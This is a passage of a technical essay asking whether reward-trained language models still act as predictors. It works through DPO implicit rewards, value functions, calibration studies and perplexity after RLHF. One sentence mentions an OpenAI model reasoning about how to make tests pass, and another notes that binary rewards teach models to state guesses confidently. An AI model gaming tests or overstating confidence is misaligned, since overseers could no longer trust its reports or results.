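Unlike the action view, this view still treats a reward-trained model's outputs as predictions, but it changes what the model predicts. On this view, a model trained with RLHF predicts which response a judge will approve of, and a model trained with RLVR predicts which token will lead to a correct answer. Piper comes close to this view in describing a chatbot as a machine that identifies the response its creators will most approve of. So does the commenter who said that a fine-tuned model's token probabilities measure how good a continuation is.

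The networks that predict reward during training are usually not the one that generates the replies. The view is tempting because reward training often involves such predictions.

### The networks that predict reward

A reward model trains on judges' recorded choices, so it is a predictor in the scored sense. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual loss for one comparison as

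*−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )*

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ turns the difference *d* between two scores into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)). When one response scores one point higher than another, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not. This is the log loss again, with the judge's choice in place of the target token.

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore built a judge that gives the probability that an answer is correct, and calibrated it on 1,024 labelled responses. They used this probability as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics. On the answers the model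 wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying network but took its probabilities from the next token.

The trained model's score on a mathematics test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, about the same as when an answer key supplied the reward. On problems the original model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 percent were. The judge's outputs were predictions that could be wrong, while the model being trained only had to write answers that the judge rated highly.

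PPO trains an additional network, called a value function, to estimate future reward. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the chance that the model will finish correctly from a given point in the rollout. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after a line of algebra, that line was probably a mistake. Training compares each estimate with how the rollout ended, using the squared error or the log loss. The value function doesn't write the rollout, so its estimate cannot affect how the rollout ends, and it too predicts in the scored sense.

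According to Manvi and colleagues, these predictions are difficult because a value function must infer both the right answer and what the model will do next, and it has only one result per rollout to learn from. Its estimates are often too noisy to be useful, and many recent methods do without it. Manvi and colleagues improved the estimates by giving the value function other rollouts for the same problem, together with their rewards. They had to withhold the result of the rollout it was assessing, because a value function given that result can copy it, which makes its predictions perfect and every advantage zero.

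The earlier example, in which answer A is right for 70 percent of questions that the model cannot tell apart, shows how a value function differs from a policy. Once training has led the policy to always answer A, a good value function estimates a 0.7 chance of success before the model answers, while the policy gives A a probability of 1. That probability is the right output when each correct answer earns a point, but it would be badly overconfident as a prediction of success.

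RLVR with GRPO uses neither of these networks, so if anything predicts reward there, it has to be the policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best mathematical case that a policy can predict approval comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses. Its derivation starts from the optimum of the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, where each response has its reference probability *p0(y)* multiplied by exp(*r*/*b*) and rescaled by *Z*. Solving for the reward gives

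*r(y) = b × log( p(y) / p0(y) ) + b × log Z*

The first term on the right is called the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the implicit reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

*−log σ( b × log( p(chosen) / p0(chosen) ) − b × log( p(rejected) / p0(rejected) ) )*

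Suppose that *b* = 1 and the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. Training changes these to 0.03 and 0.02, so the first response is 1.5 times as likely as before and the second is half as likely. Dividing 1.5 by 0.5 gives predicted odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent chance, that a judge prefers the first. Before training, the model matched the reference model, so the predicted chance was 50 percent for every comparison.

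The 75 percent is a prediction in the scored sense, because the loss compares it with a choice a judge has already made. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update depends on how wrong the prediction was. If the judge chose the first response, the update has a weight of 0.25, the probability the model gave to the other choice. They also prove that implicit rewards can represent any reward function that fits the preference formula, up to a constant for each prompt.

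The implicit reward can be read as a prediction of a judge's choice only if judges' choices follow this formula. For example, the formula cannot represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores has that order. The model must also have fitted the comparisons well enough to predict new ones.

If a model was trained by reinforcement learning, the ratio equals the reward only if training also reached the exact optimum of an objective with a KL penalty. This is because training never used the ratio to predict a judge's choice. Training can miss that optimum, as the work on coverage collapse shows. Without a penalty, *b* is zero, and the formula gives every response an implicit reward of zero, however much its probability has changed.

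The ratio can also be computed where no judge was involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare two base models from different companies, by computing the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. This usefully describes how the two differ, but it doesn't make Llama a prediction of anyone's approval. The paper also found that very unlikely tokens distort the raw differences. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, whereas one that rises from 1 to 50 percent has a log ratio of only 3.9. The paper therefore gives more weight to tokens that are likely under at least one of the models.

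### Token ratios as advantages

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, prove that, at the optimum, each term is an advantage:

*b × log( p(token) / p0(token) ) = reward for the token + V(after) − V(before)*

*V* is the reward that the optimal model would receive from that point on, minus the KL penalty it would incur. With a checker, the reward for every token but the last is zero, so the ratio measures how much the token raised *V*.

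Suppose the reference model begins a solution with "First" or "Let" equally often, and succeeds 60 percent of the time after "First" and 20 percent after "Let". At *b* = 1, *V* is 0.52 at the start, 0.71 after "First" and 0.30 after "Let". The advantages are therefore about +0.19 and −0.23, and the optimal model begins with "First" about 60 percent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for "First", 0.60 / 0.50, is also about 0.19. One could therefore recover the advantage of "First" from these probabilities without running any rollouts.

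Of the mathematical results, this one comes closest to showing that a policy predicts which token leads to success. It holds only at the exact optimum, with a KL penalty and preferences that depend on the sum of the token rewards. Like the Bayesian formula, it also fits any language model, even a base model that no judge has influenced, because every model is optimal for some reward. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and adds that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward". Instead, DPO adjusts the reward for which the policy is already optimal.

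To test whether the token ratios were meaningful in practice, Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a correct summary of a forum post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The ratios from a DPO-trained model identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers presented this as an encouraging example and said larger studies were needed.

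### Why a likely response need not be a good one

Neither result makes a response's raw probability an estimate of its reward. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.001 and response B a probability of 0.1. A has a reward of 2, and every other response has a reward of 0. With *b* = 1, the optimum is as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
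|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0073 | 1.994 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0994 | −0.006 |

B is still about 13.5 times as likely as A, although a judge would prefer A 88 percent of the time. Someone who sees only the trained model's probabilities would therefore conclude that B is better. The log ratios differ by exactly 2, the difference in reward. Each is 0.006 lower than the corresponding reward because of the constant for the prompt.

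A becomes more likely than B when *b* falls below about 0.43, and at *b* = 0.1 it is almost five million times as likely. The raw probabilities then rank the two responses correctly but hugely exaggerate the difference, since one judge in eight would prefer B.

Training can even make an approved response less likely. In the example with odds of 3 to 1, suppose the probability of the chosen response had fallen from 0.02 to 0.015 and that of the rejected one from 0.04 to 0.01. The ratios of new to old probability would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the odds would still be 3 to 1 and the prediction 75 percent. Developers often observe such falls during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the falls are expected when the reference model was trained on the chosen responses, because any move away from that model lowers the average log ratio on the text the reference model tends to produce.

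### How often trained models rank the preferred response higher

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models give the preferred response in a pair the higher probability, which they called ranking accuracy. They tested open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO on 1,000 pairs from each of several datasets, and most of the models scored below 60 percent.

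On one dataset, four models scored between 40 and 42 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. This is partly because people often prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. After an adjustment for length, the models scored 53 or 54 percent.

Chen and colleagues also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share *a* of judges prefers one response to another, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the first rather than the second by (*a* / (1 − *a*)) to the power 1/*b*. For A and B, *a* is 0.88 and the factor is about 7.4, which is too small to overcome odds of 1 to 100. On the same dataset, without the length adjustment, perfect training would have given the four models accuracies of 93 to 99 percent at the median value of *b*. The models therefore fell far short of the optimum, which they would have to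 reach for their ratios to be read as rewards.

The same team then trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe most fully, the loss fell steadily. But when the model did best on new data, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the gap in pairs it already ranked correctly.

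A model can predict the judges' preference between A and B perfectly and still rank the two wrongly. At *b* = 1, A becomes more probable than B only when the implicit rewards predict a chance of more than 99 percent that a judge prefers A. A perfect prediction would be 88 percent, which leaves B more probable. Low ranking accuracy is therefore strong evidence against reading raw probabilities as approval, but weaker evidence against reading implicit rewards that way. Chen and colleagues also make this distinction, and consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because the software samples from the probabilities, not the ratios. However, late in training, ranking accuracy kept rising while GPT-4 judged the model's responses to be getting worse.

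### Later tests of implicit rewards

More recent studies tested the ratios directly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of six small language models, using the same comparisons and loss. One computed its score from the network's internal representation of the response, as ordinary reward models do, and the other used the implicit reward. The table shows how often each ranked a pair correctly after training on general conversations.

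| Test | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit rewards contained information about approval, and they did better on the unfamiliar subjects, but they depended too much on exact wording. In a simpler test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer a few phrases expressing agreement over a few expressing disagreement. The implicit rewards ranked these phrases perfectly but ranked only about 2 percent of paraphrased pairs correctly, which means the preference had reversed. Ordinary reward models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. One likely reason for the difference is that raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of "Certainly" in the same position, although a judge would approve of both.

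The same study shows that a model can predict approval accurately and still fail to write what deserves it. The task concerned routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Implicit rewards distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3 percent of new pairs, yet the same models could not write a single valid route. This is a more extreme version of the case of A and B, because a valid route can become a hundred times as likely as before and still be far too unlikely to appear in a sample.

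The token ratios have proved less reliable than the first example suggested. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that training constrains only the total for a whole response, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens would fit. They tested the ratios on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a worked solution. With a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, implicit rewards scored 27.8 out of 100 after training with DPO and 25.4 after training on right-or-wrong labels. The score rose to 39.1 when they trained the ratio as a value function, to predict from each point in the solution whether it would end correctly.

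*Se-DPO* (2026) also found only limited overlap between the tokens with the largest implicit rewards at earlier stages of training and those at the end. Results for whole responses are better. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.75 between implicit and true rewards among rollouts for the same prompt. If there were no ties, the implicit rewards would order 75 to 88 percent of pairs correctly. These figures come from models that developers trained to supply rewards, so they are weak evidence about the ratios of an ordinary chatbot.

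### Which quantity predicts approval

After DPO, the difference between two responses' implicit rewards is the quantity in a policy that best deserves to be called a prediction. It gives a probability that a judge will prefer one response to the other. Training scores that probability against real choices, and it can be tested on new ones. But the difference is defined only for a pair of finished responses, takes two models to compute, and is never used by the chatbot's software to pick a token.

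After PPO or GRPO, the same ratio may still correlate with reward, and an engineer could use it as an estimate. That estimate would be the engineer's prediction, based on how training changed the model, because training never compared the ratio with a judge's choice or a checker's verdict. Under all of these methods, the token probabilities themselves are not predictions of approval unless a developer uses a particular token to express a probability and scores that probability.

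A policy might also estimate approval internally before it writes, and that estimate would be a prediction in the belief sense. The OpenAI model that reasoned about how to make tests pass presumably had some expectation of what would pass. But such an estimate would not make the chatbot's words predictions, any more than a chess program's estimate of its chances of winning makes its next move a prediction.

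## Whether the probabilities still match what happens

If a reward-trained model's outputs are predictions in the scored sense, its probabilities should match some outcome that the model does not control. Next-token training pushes a model towards this match because log loss is a proper scoring rule, but a reward for correct answers can push it away. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' confidence with how often the models are right, and by measuring how well the models predict text that people wrote.

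### Multiple-choice questions and GPT-4

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer is a single token, such as A, B, C or D, and that token's probability is the model's confidence.

In an early and much-cited example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after its later training. The base model was close to perfectly calibrated, but calibration was clearly worse after the later training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the report and later studies as evidence that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF damage calibration.

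A before-and-after comparison can't show which of those two stages made calibration worse. Single-letter answers are also a narrow test. When a chatbot answers in sentences, "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so neither string's probability is the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers, regardless of wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, choosing tokens in exact proportion to the model's probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning. For short answers to mathematics problems, a program compared the final results. For most other answers, another language model extracted the main answer from each response and identified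 which ones had the same meaning.

The model's confidence is the share of responses that give its most common answer. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", 10 to "Rome" and 5 to "Berlin", the model's answer is Paris, with a confidence of 70 percent. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right about 70 percent of the time across all the questions where its confidence is about 70 percent.

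Nobody trains a base model to have this property. Next-token training scores one token at a time and never groups responses by meaning, so it is not obvious that the property should appear.

### Why next-token training could produce it

Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a theorem about easy improvements. Suppose that whenever a model is 70 percent confident in its most common answer, that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. A simple rule would then lower the model's log loss. Whenever the model's confidence is 70 percent, the rule reduces the probability of every response that gives the most common answer until those responses total 60 percent, and scales up all the others until they total 40 percent.

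The rule multiplies the probabilities in the most common group by 0.6 / 0.7 and all the others by 0.4 / 0.3. The log loss therefore rises by about 0.154 on the 60 percent of questions where the most common answer is right and falls by about 0.288 on the other 40 percent, an average fall of about 0.023 per question. Different wordings of the same answer keep their relative probabilities, so the rule doesn't affect how well the model predicts phrasing.

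The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind would lower its log loss. This follows from the formula for the next-token update, *target − p*. If one score controlled the whole of the most common group, its average update would be the accuracy minus the confidence, here 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. When accuracy equals confidence at every level of confidence, the average update is always zero. Log loss curves upwards in every direction when plotted against the scores, so a point where the average update is zero is a minimum.

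Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for every model and every way of grouping answers. The equivalence alone doesn't imply that any actual model is calibrated, and the two steps needed to complete the argument are partly conjecture.

One assumption is that next-token training leaves no easy way to improve the model's predictions. An earlier theorem about neural networks supports a weaker version of this assumption. The assumption is also modest, since it doesn't require a base model to be close to the best possible predictor. Whether it holds depends on how developers train the model. Some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they learn from a similar loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training for accuracy after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text and stop earlier.

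The other step concerns which improvements are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. To do that, it needs to estimate at each token which answer the response will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available, a small additional computation is enough to apply the rule, but they do not prove that training would find that computation.

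The argument leads to the testable prediction that a model trained on log loss should be calibrated wherever it can tell, from the question alone, how its own answers would be distributed. It doesn't need to know which answer is correct.

### What more than 650 tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They included both base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from four datasets: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems, trivia, and factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o. Each prompt contained five solved examples showing the model whether to answer in a word or two, in a full sentence, or with its reasoning first. These combinations produced more than 650 tests.

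Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

Many of the instruction-following versions were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. They were trained with different mixtures of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, DPO and RLVR, so this result doesn't isolate one cause. A closer comparison used the base model Mistral-7B and two versions of it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

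This comparison helps answer the question that the GPT-4 plots left open. Supervised fine-tuning also changes how a model answers, but it still applies log loss to a target token, and it harmed calibration less than DPO did. Nakkiran and colleagues say that DPO lacks a proper loss. Its log loss applies only to judges' choices, so nothing in the training compares the probability of an answer with how often that answer is right. The comparison covers only one lineage, and the DPO stage also introduced new data, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

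Strictly speaking, a base model's confidence matches what the reference text contains. On trivia, this is nearly always the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because much of what people write about these topics is wrong. A base model could be confident in a wrong answer there and still predict human text quite well.

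A good result on this test does not show that a model predicts, either. A reward-trained model that answers every question correctly in all 50 samples has 100 percent confidence and 100 percent accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. A model that always gives the same answer can be overconfident by no more than its error rate. The test is therefore informative only on questions that a model often gets wrong, and fewer standard datasets contain such questions as models improve.

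### Reasoning breaks calibration without any reward

On the two mathematics datasets, base models were miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering, but calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer at once. These models had received no reward training, so miscalibration alone is not a sign that a model has learned from rewards.

The base models were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a school arithmetic problem give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the confidence in it is only 60 percent. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100 percent and confidence is far lower.

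Overconfidence is a better sign of reward training than miscalibration alone, though not a reliable one. The instruction-following models that reasoned first were overconfident on the harder mathematics problems, but they were underconfident on school arithmetic, as the base models were.

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this failure. Their argument requires a model to be able to tell at the start what answer it will reach, which it usually can't do before a long calculation. To test this, they trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers the model would give. The models tended to be well calibrated when the add-on could learn this, and had large calibration errors when it could not, which was mainly when they reasoned before answering. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism,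 although it comes from 15 combinations of model and answering style on a single dataset.

### Models trained to reason

Current models combine long reasoning with heavy RLVR, so either could disturb their calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers. They also argue mathematically that changes to a network that raise its accuracy conflict with changes that reduce its calibration error. The earlier example of a model that learns to answer A every time, although A is right only 70 percent of the time, is a simple case of this conflict. In their experiments, which covered mathematics and programming, a modified training method removed much of the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. The damage therefore comes from a particular reward and is not an unavoidable result of reasoning well.

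*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards also encourage guessing. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model can learn to write such guesses as confidently as answers it has good grounds for.

Researchers can also ask a model to judge its own answer and read off the probability it gives to "true". *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose training included reinforcement learning. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the model rated the right one higher 47 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. A gap that small mostly suggests that the ratings carried no information, though the paper calls them anti-correlated with correctness. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning is the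 reason, but one small model can't establish that.

After reinforcement learning, the confidence a model states in words may be better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* summarises earlier work that found this pattern in instruction-following models, though they were still prone to overconfidence. A model's written claims can therefore still be fair predictions in the belief sense after its token probabilities have stopped being good predictions in the scored sense.

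### Predicting text that other people wrote

According to both the persona model and the Bayesian reading of RLHF, a reward-trained model still predicts text, only different text. Measuring the model's log loss on documents tests the simpler claim that it still predicts text in general. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average log loss per token, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A model that gave every target token a probability of 0.2 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were always choosing among five equally likely tokens.

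In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared how well base and RLHF-trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predict text. They used nine collections: Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news articles and further papers (both published after the models were released), instructions with answers, and three sets of conversations with assistants. The RLHF models were consistently worse at this than the base models they came from.

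The results on conversations are the most informative. A model trained to be an assistant can be expected to get worse at continuing an encyclopaedia. But if RLHF had only redirected the model's predictions from the web in general to helpful dialogue, the model should have become better at predicting helpful dialogue, and it became worse. A defender of the persona model could answer that these conversations feature other assistants, and that the language model now predicts only the assistant it was trained to be. But then text from other sources could no longer test the persona model.

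Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, but the RLHF models still did not catch up. Hubinger and colleagues had proposed a test of this kind, reasoning that a model that is only a conditioned predictor should be easy to train back to its earlier predictions. The result counts against the idea that the RLHF models are only conditioned predictors, although more training might have closed the gap. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the lost ability is not trivial.

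A few very improbable tokens can give an otherwise good predictor high perplexity, because log loss is about 18 for a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a hundred million. Perplexity might also be high because RLHF made the model overconfident without changing how it ranks tokens, in which case a simple rescaling of the probabilities could fix much of the problem.

Li and colleagues checked this with a test that ignores the size of the probabilities. They measured how far down each model's list of guesses the correct last word of a story passage appeared. With RLHF, the word's average position slipped from 7.6 to 10.0 for the smaller Llama 2 model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the larger one, so RLHF had changed the order of the guesses too. The larger model still ranked the correct word first almost as often as before (66.5 percent of the time, down from 67.6), but the smaller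 model did so much less often (56.7 percent, down from 68.4).

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and received little reward training by later standards. The studies of reasoning models discussed above measure confidence in answers, not perplexity on other people's documents, so they add evidence on calibration but do not repeat this experiment.

### The perplexity figures of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published perplexity figures for their own models in November and December 2026, which might look like a modern version of the test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress for the industry. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the accompanying data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company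 had held back from training. Anthropic replied with a similar curve.

Both companies measured base models. The chart's point labelled GPT-6.2 Astra represents the network before reward training, not the product people use. Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The figures show that the base models developers build on are getting better at predicting text, but they do not show how well a finished assistant predicts it.

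A model's ability can grow considerably without better text prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that time to later training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan's post makes the same point by comparing individual models. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the base models of GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, about 0.904 and 0.902, but the finished models score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

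Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on a general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models overall. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved after next-token training, including how long models reason, so the gain can't be attributed to reward training alone.

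In a footnote, Ivanov describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that eventually appears. The model would be useless for predicting text, but it could be arbitrarily good at proving theorems or writing programs. The example illustrates that success at tasks does not require probabilities that match human writing.

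### Predicting one's own text

Reward-trained models predict one kind of text, their own, better than base models do. Li and colleagues found that when an RLHF model continues its own writing, its most likely next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, whether the model or a person wrote the text. On human writing, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models.

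A model's low perplexity on its own text follows partly from how perplexity is defined. If the software samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the expected log loss on that text depends only on how concentrated those probabilities are. A model that always wrote the same sentence would have a perplexity of 1, the best possible, without predicting anything outside its control.

To try to rule out repetitiveness as the explanation, Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that the RLHF and base models produced equally varied wording. The base model was still less confident. The wording also varied in different places. When an RLHF model answered the same prompt 100 times, the most common run of ten tokens appeared, on average, in 60 of the answers. Between these fixed passages, which they call anchor spans, the wording varied freely. They found no comparable pattern in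 base models. They also trained simple classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from a network's internal activity. These predicted the next few tokens of an RLHF model's own text more accurately than those of a base model's own text.

Li and colleagues suggest that acting requires this kind of predictability, because someone who plans a long piece of work must be able to rely on what they will do later. A base model samples from the whole range of human documents, and it continues whatever it has just written, so a slip can affect everything that follows. If each token had a 0.1 percent chance of sending a response off course, a response of 1,000 tokens would go off course about 63 percent of the time. Returning to familiar passages makes later steps more certain, so the model can prepare for them. A predictor of documents, however, has to keep all the uncertainty that real documents contain.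 Li and colleagues therefore expect some trade-off between predicting and acting in any network of fixed size.

This is a reasonable account of why narrow outputs might be useful. It is compatible with Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, because that thesis is about the options someone is choosing between now, not the later steps of a plan. But the anchor spans may have a simpler explanation. Training on average reward tends to concentrate probability on a few high-scoring responses even when a task needs no planning, and judges may have liked stock passages. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. A need to be predictable to oneself also doesn't prevent a large network from predicting other people when asked to, just as a chess player with a fixed style can study an opponent's. Li and colleagues propose systems that combine an acting model with a separate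 predicting one.

Reasoning models also complicate the suggestion. A model reasons at length because it cannot yet predict its answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that this makes reasoning powerful but also breaks their mechanism for calibration. A reasoning model may be able to predict its method, such as checking a result twice, without being able to predict the result.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that log loss can bring a model's confidence into line with its accuracy only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers. The RLHF models that Li and colleagues studied were better at predicting their own outputs, but such models tend to be less calibrated. These findings are compatible because the effect of self-prediction on calibration depends on the training. When a model predicts its answers perfectly but is often wrong, log loss lowers its confidence, whereas a right-or-wrong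 reward does not.

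## How far reward training moves a model from its text predictor

Researchers can also compare a reward-trained model directly with its base model. If reward training mostly selects among continuations that were already likely under the base model, the trained model may look like a text predictor with a few adjustments. That description fits less well if the trained model produces solutions the base model would almost never write. Studies have found both, and the findings conflict less than they seem to.

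### Which tokens change

Akgül and colleagues compared four base models, each with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with versions of them trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Each base model answered the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, always writing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers recorded which token the reward-trained version gave the highest probability after the same text.

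| Base model and training method | Preference changed, within the base model's top five | Preference changed, outside the top five | Average rank of the new preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The two models in a pair ranked the same token first at 96 to 99 percent of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's top token usually ranked around second in the base model. Akgül and colleagues write that the trained model's top token never fell outside the base model's top five, but their results table shows that 0.01 to 0.12 percent did. Most changes came where the base model had spread its probability over several tokens.

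The researchers then generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. This raised accuracy to exactly the trained model's level. Substituting random tokens from the base model's top 20 did not improve accuracy and often lowered it.

The exact match is unsurprising, because when both models always write their most probable token, correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer almost word for word. It is more informative that so few corrections were enough. The random substitutions are a weak comparison, since many of a model's top 20 tokens make no sense in context. Always substituting the base model's second choice would have been a harder test.

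Another of their tests doesn't have this built-in result. They substituted the trained model's token only where the base model's uncertainty passed a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. These substitutions matched the trained model's performance in one pair of models and recovered much of the gain in the others.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among abilities a model already has, and that a much cheaper method can do the same. Their method takes 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves, collects 20 responses to each, and trains only at positions where the model is uncertain. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 58.6 to 70.6 percent on MATH-500 for about $5. Two versions trained with full reinforcement learning scored 65.6 and 73.2 percent, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. The method still uses a reward, although Akgül and colleagues describe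 it as free of reinforcement learning. It checks each response and multiplies the update by an advantage, but it doesn't repeatedly sample from the model as it improves.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found a similar pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The team compared the base and trained models' probabilities for all likely tokens, not just the top-ranked token. With a tightly constrained training method, the probabilities hardly changed at more than 98 percent of positions. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes and has no KL penalty, they hardly changed at more than 83 percent. Substituting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's output gradually raised its accuracy to the trained model's level. Accuracy fell again when the team substituted a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the trained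 model's output.

### Success over many attempts

Letting a base model try each problem many times is a more direct way to find out what it can already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts succeeded. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, reward-trained models beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version.

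An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 percent of its attempts and another in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and reduces the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5 to 45 percent. But within 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

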